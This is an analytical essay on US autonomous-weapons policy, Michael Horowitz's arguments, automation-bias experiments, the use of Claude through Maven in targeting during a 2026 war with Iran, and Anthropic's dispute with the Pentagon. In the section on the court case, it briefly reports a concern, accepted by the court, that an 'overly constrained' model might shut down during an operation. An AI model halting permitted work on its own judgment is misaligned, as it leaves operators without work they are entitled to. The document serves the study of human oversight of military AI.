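CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year to keep up with the technology. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists another aim, ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

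### Three myths

Horowitz thinks people inside and outside the Pentagon have misread the directive in opposite ways. Campaigners seemed to believe the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials believed policy prohibited them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an article for War on the Rocks, he rejects three myths that he says persisted after the directive was rewritten.

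The directive bans no autonomous weapons, contrary to one misconception. Any weapon, autonomous or not, would fail its legal review if troops could not use it lawfully.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop," meaning a person who must approve each engagement, though some people believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional.

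The last myth is that the directive restricts research, experiments and prototypes. Horowitz is right that these don't need senior approval, because the first review comes later. But he overstates the point when he writes that nothing in the directive regulates them, since it sets standards for design and testing. A prototype may also need senior approval before troops take it into combat.

He argues that these myths delay useful weapons because officials fear rules that do not exist. This is plausible and matches his and Plumb's complaint about misunderstood safeguards, but he doesn't name a delayed weapon. His evidence is mostly about loose language, such as a senior Air Force official's use of "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, which the US government has consistently opposed.

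### Why he prefers "judgment" to "loop"

The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that an informed person who is accountable for the result decides to use force before the weapon uses it, but need not watch the weapon afterwards.

He objects to the language of loops because it implies constant supervision, which many ordinary weapons don't have. In a March 2026 interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he described a missile that homes in on enemy radars. A pilot launches it at what seems to be a legitimate target. After flying some distance, it turns on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody can call it back if the radar turns out to be on top of a hospital. Militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s. Horowitz thinks they are far better than the area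 bombing of the Second World War, and he doesn't want a rule on autonomy to ban them by accident.

Horowitz used to find the phrase "human in the loop" more useful. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes a paper in which he and Scharre classified weapons by whether a human was in or out of the loop. He still accepts the phrase for nuclear weapons, where US policy since 2022 has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

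His four examples of human judgment run from a gun already in service to a tank that would be very hard to build:

| Weapon | What people decide | What the weapon decides | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | A commander authorises its use; an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats to handle | Which incoming threats to shoot, and when | Yes |
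| AI-guided air-to-air missile | A commander authorises force; an operator launches the missile | Which aircraft to hit, once its seeker is on | No |
| Autonomous combat aircraft | A commander authorises force and sends the aircraft to attack enemy bombers | Which bombers to attack, and when to fire | Not specified |
| Autonomous tank | Commanders give it a narrow mission, and people oversee it closely | Much less, with current AI | Probably |

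The Phalanx is the easiest case. The Navy has used it since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, and it is exempt from senior review because it is purely defensive. The AI-guided missile is also close to current practice. Pilots already fire missiles that guide themselves to a target, and Horowitz says the new one differs mainly in having a smarter seeker.

The combat aircraft is a bigger step than Horowitz acknowledges. He counts two human decisions for the gun and the missile, one by a commander and one by an operator on the spot, but only the commander's for the aircraft. That decision could come long before the first shot and could cover several attacks. To make up for this, he relies on testing, which would first have to show that the software could identify the right bombers accurately.

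He expects a tank to need much more oversight because it would encounter many kinds of targets and situations. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

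Ramos's own story complicates both sides of the argument. In 2009 he had radio intercepts, and his snipers and machine-gunners had both reported enemy movement. He gave permission to fire, his men shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgment failed, and Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing. But he could tell his commander at once that the decision was his. He believes AI can never replace that judgment in ground combat, however much data or computing power it has. Horowitz allows that large advances in AI might change his view of the tank. Horowitz's position is safer given how fast AI has improved, although success in mathematics and software is poor evidence that a machine can judge what is happening on a street.

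### How autonomous is it?

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, which CFR published in October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, and that even asking whether it is autonomous is a mistake. They define autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and they want a policy framework that deals with that degree. People now use the same terms for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a Terminator-like machine that decides whom to kill, and this confusion contributed to this year's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

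The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that one American gun system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, could fit any of the Pentagon's three categories, depending on how its crew uses it. Noah Tan gives a newer example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike. The drones are therefore capable of autonomy but operate as semi-autonomous weapons by human choice.

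But rules are harder to write for a spectrum than for a category, because officials still have to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive's test of who selected the target is reasonable, but Tan shows that it can be hard to apply. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a human selected. Tan wants the Pentagon to say how tightly an operator must define a target group, which would be a modest and useful change.

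Horowitz and Kahn also divide military decisions into three stages. Leaders first decide to start an operation. Commanders and their staff then choose targets, in some militaries with the help of AI decision-support systems. Finally, operators use particular weapons against those targets. In their account, a weapon's autonomy matters only at this last stage, so people have already made two sets of decisions before the weapon starts searching for a target.

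The stages are less separate in Horowitz's example of the combat aircraft. The commander chooses a type of target, enemy bombers, and the aircraft chooses which ones to attack, so the weapon does some of the targeting. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. Horowitz and Kahn would keep decision-support software separate from weapon systems because people decide whether to act on its recommendations. Their distinction holds as long as those people actually decide, but the CSIS definition fits better if the software starts to order strikes itself.

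### Is judgment before launch enough?

According to The Cipher Brief, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons to keep meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. These critics think a commander's general authorisation is too remote from the killing.

A 2024 Ukrainian attack illustrates their concern. A swarm of ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that the people launching the swarm knew "everything will be dead" in the area they had selected. They chose the place and time but did not judge whether to attack each person there. If a civilian had walked into the field after launch, or a soldier had tried to surrender, no human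 would have decided whether to spare them.

Horowitz answers that older weapons have the same limitation, since nobody can recall a radar-homing missile either. That is persuasive for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but less so for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because more can change in that time. The directive requires the weapon to stay within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, but sets no maximum for either. This objection is a better argument for firm limits on duration and area than for a complete ban.

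A second concern is that accountability could become nominal. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) records. Horowitz often makes the same point, and told Schneider that the requirement applies to everything from a bow and arrow to an autonomous weapon. But naming a responsible commander does not settle what happens after a mistake. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and is poorly suited to machine-learning systems that react to countless features of their surroundings. A commander who uses a tested weapon in good faith, and could not have predicted its error, may be nominally responsible without having done anything a court would punish.

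The same can happen when a commander fires an ordinary missile based on bad intelligence, so autonomy did not create the problem, though it could make it more common. The directive's best protection is its requirement that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do, because someone who knew its limits and ignored them is easier to hold to account.

When Schneider asked why anyone should rely on these rules if the Pentagon's leaders might ignore the law, Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all. He said the law of war keeps people involved in decisions about force, because it requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. His reply leaves out one effect of autonomy. Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and a weapon that selects its own targets leaves fewer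 people in a position to refuse.

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they worked perfectly, because they believe a machine should never choose a human being to kill. Horowitz told Schneider that he does not find the ethical arguments very persuasive if a person remains accountable and the weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old. If the weapons are that reliable, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz proposes asking whether present choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law. A more accurate weapon could still make that future more likely if it made leaders more willing to use force.

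The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. Horowitz says it is easier to imagine reliable autonomous weapons against ships and planes than against individual people, and hardest to imagine one that judges whether a person is a combatant. The directive's exemptions reflect a similar distinction, since none of them lets an autonomous weapon select people without senior review. A ban on weapons that select people would not affect his four examples, except perhaps the tank. It would still go further than he does, because he opposes treating any type of autonomous weapon as prohibited.

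The remaining dispute is about who can change the rules. The directive is Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress, and "appropriate" has no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the law should set a minimum level of human involvement. Its paper, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), accepts that weapons such as the Phalanx have selected targets for decades, but says the technology behind autonomy has changed. That is a fair answer to Horowitz's use of precedent, since he told Schneider that the older systems often run on deterministic software. Their safety record is weak evidence of how safe a weapon that recognises targets by machine learning would be.

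A legal minimum for human judgment would be hard to draft, for the same reason Horowitz objects to describing humans as in or out of "the loop". A law requiring a person to approve every target would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode and many homing missiles. Requiring only that a commander authorise the use of force would add little to the existing law of war. A workable minimum would have to fall between the two, for example by requiring a person to approve any attack in which the weapon selects people as targets.

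## Commanders' trust in AI, and who should set limits on its use

Horowitz thinks the greatest danger from military AI is that senior leaders will trust its advice too much. In the March 2026 interview, he told Schneider he was not very worried about a rogue drone swarm, because armed forces are cautious about weapons and test them, and whoever activates a swarm has to answer for what it does. Operators also work under procedures, training and incentives that "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders". A general or defence secretary who knows little about AI could follow a bad recommendation about a whole campaign.

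Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. Both have contributed to deaths. Two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system killed three people, partly because its users relied on automated settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's computer's correct identification of it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

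### Testing for automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024) describes an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had ten tries at identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds, and the picture hid some of the aircraft's features. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

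People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After getting advice from an AI, those with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows reliance on AI more than error. The fall among experts is also uncertain, because only 25 people in the sample correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. The experiment also does not test Horowitz's claim about senior leaders, because he and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior personnel would do, partly to justify using the general public as participants.

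In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

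The two groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, about 45 percent. That figure may mean little, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the comparison uses 516, nearly all of them.

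Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI chatbots were far more common. They also warn that official procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves will cause harm even if no operator is biased. That supports Horowitz's concern about the top of the hierarchy, though neither study included senior officers.

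Other research suggests that people can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. But they also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An officer reviewing a long list of targets could make both mistakes. Better AI may not solve the lack of effort, since a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate.

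### Maven in the war with Iran

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before the war, twenty people in one Army corps had used Maven to match a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand.

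A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Readers can't work out from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have studied some sites for years. But when a small staff replaces a large one, each person has more to check.

It is much less clear whether AI caused any particular mistake. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, brought criticism of the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this is one outsider's interpretation. No one has proven that Maven or Claude recommended the school as a target, or that an officer accepted such a recommendation without checking it. Bad intelligence has also led people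 to bomb the wrong building when AI wasn't involved.

Critics have a stronger case when they describe the general risk. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI leaves less time to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians (2026, *Questions for Congress*).

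Early reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that helped identify suspected fighters in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, senior commanders made the crucial decision, as Horowitz would expect. But they may have understood the system well and accepted the risk anyway, and training against automation bias would not change such a choice.

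### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or "fully autonomous weapons". It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted both restrictions removed and argued that they could compromise military operations.

After months of negotiation failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military contracts. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* dates this to February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) puts the designation in March. OpenAI agreed to a replacement deal on February 27. Still, within hours US forces were using Claude in Iran, because Maven depended on it.

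Horowitz called the quarrel "needless". He agreed with Anthropic that large language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons, and he said the Pentagon was not using them that way or asking to. He doubted that a weapon run by such a model would pass the Pentagon's own review, because it is hard to work out how to test a general-purpose model for that job. In their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he and Kahn added that weapons need narrow software with clear limits, and that it is unclear what a language model would add.

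Horowitz objected to Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons", which has no agreed meaning and differs from the term in the Pentagon's own policy. Clearer language might have calmed the public argument, especially as Anthropic accepted that autonomous weapons could make sense in principle, but it would probably not have settled the dispute. If Horowitz is right that the Pentagon had no plans to put Claude in weapons, then it was refusing a limit on something it did not intend to do, and the two sides were fighting over who could set limits on the military's use of AI.

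OpenAI instead let the Pentagon use its models only through the cloud, on remote servers. Its head of national security argued that this keeps the models out of weapons, which need AI running on board, or "at the edge". Horowitz was "reasonably sympathetic" to this argument. He said an autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud can't control it.

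The distinction is useful but leaves gaps. A drone with a working data link could in principle query a remote model and then fire without anyone's approval. More importantly, a cloud-only rule does not restrict advice about targets. Claude helped select targets in Iran without being aboard any weapon, and Horowitz worries most about the use of AI to advise commanders.

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

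On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

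Even a company that wins in court can restrict only the use of its own product. By May the Pentagon had increased the number of AI suppliers it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned of "a race to the bottom" if contracts go to whichever company drops its limits first.

### Rules from Congress

A law could bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. Its rules for autonomous weapons and military AI stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. But Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

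Horowitz and Kahn object that the Senate draft has "dozens of pages of specific, micro-level regulation", which they attribute to confusion about what autonomy means. Detailed definitions could go out of date or cover ordinary homing missiles by mistake. However, Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it could correct them about as often as the Pentagon must now review Directive 3000.09.

The best argument for a law is that the Pentagon can't waive it. In a January strategy, the department set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. The board can probably waive some of the directive's testing rules. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find their weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers,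 but they point out that the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match its longer list of suppliers.

Advocates of a law disagree about how much it should do. ARI (2026) urged the armed services committees to ensure that service members make the final decision on using lethal autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue that Congress's proposals still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that without ways to hold people accountable, the bill might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

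Automation bias makes that last objection serious. Even if a law required a person to approve every strike, a tired officer could approve hundreds without properly checking them. It might help more to limit how many targets one person reviews and to record how often reviewers overrule the AI. Horowitz and Kahn dislike detailed rules of this kind, though the Pentagon could also adopt them itself.

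Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. On December 3, Congress was still weighing what to include, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's act, including one for a common way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

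### International agreements

National laws don't bind other countries' armed forces. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI are meant to build some agreement between countries, but support for them has shrunk. About sixty countries endorsed the closing documents in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries did, and neither the United States nor China was among them. China had already declined to sign in 2024, so the loss of US support was the more important change.

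In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mainly to geopolitics. The documents are unenforceable and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in line with the law of war. But countries unsure of their future relations with Washington were reluctant to sign principles it might oppose.

Horowitz and Kahn advise middle powers to carry on with the summits anyway. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have all helped to host them, and the advice is to keep inviting the great powers without worrying about how far they take part. REAIM could help armed forces learn from each other how to use AI safely, and take over some of the training work once done under a US-led declaration. Horowitz sits on REAIM's commission, but the advice is still sensible because sharing what works has little downside. Following it would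 do almost nothing to restrain the countries with the most advanced military AI.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have the more ambitious aim of binding rules. They involve 128 states and have lasted more than a decade. By the time the latest three-year mandate ended in September 2026, the experts had agreed on how to characterise these weapons but not on a definition. A review conference in November was to decide what to do with their draft text. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In 2023 a Russian diplomat said that human control was the priority for many delegations, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

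Supporters of a treaty argue that it would be harder to abandon than national policy and would give each country some assurance that its rivals accept the same limits. Hiebert fears that without shared limits, accidents and miscalculations will lead to escalation. He wants middle powers to write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the great powers see its value.

Horowitz and Kahn warn that the UN talks could lose touch with what armed forces are doing. The talks are slow partly because powerful states do not want limits, so their slowness doesn't show that agreed rules would fail. Checking compliance is a harder problem, because an inspector may not be able to tell whether the owner of a drone like the Altius plans to keep requiring an operator's approval. A treaty on weapons might also miss the problem of commanders trusting AI too much, although a 2025 draft from the talks called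 for measures against automation bias.

### If the Pentagon ignores the rules

Horowitz's case for relying on existing rules depends on the Pentagon following them and obeying the law. His critics doubt that it will. Schneider pointed to a defence secretary telling commanders to kill everyone on a boat, with no inspector general left to investigate. Hegseth himself has promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Horowitz replied that anyone who believes this should not deal with the Pentagon at all.

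Horowitz is right that a government willing to kill unlawfully doesn't need AI to do it, but he treats trust as all or nothing. The Pentagon could obey the law of war in most operations and still rush a test or waive a review. A company might reasonably sell it logistics software while refusing to help with weapons. Anthropic tried a partial refusal like this, and it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars.

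Horowitz also argues from self-interest, telling Schneider that nobody wants reliable weapons more than the soldiers whose lives depend on them. That is a good reason to expect soldiers to care about weapons that miss or hit friendly troops. It is less reassuring about foreign civilians, who suffer most of the harm when a weapon works as designed but someone has chosen the wrong target.

His warning about senior leaders also weakens his answer. These leaders write the procedures, waive the tests and decide how much risk to accept. If they are also the most likely to trust AI too much, rules they can change offer little protection against their mistakes, even when they intend to obey the law.

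Horowitz's June 2026 comments on trust in the White House brought him somewhat closer to his critics. The close congressional oversight he called for would be more flexible than the Senate's detailed rules, but it depends on the Pentagon telling Congress what it is doing.
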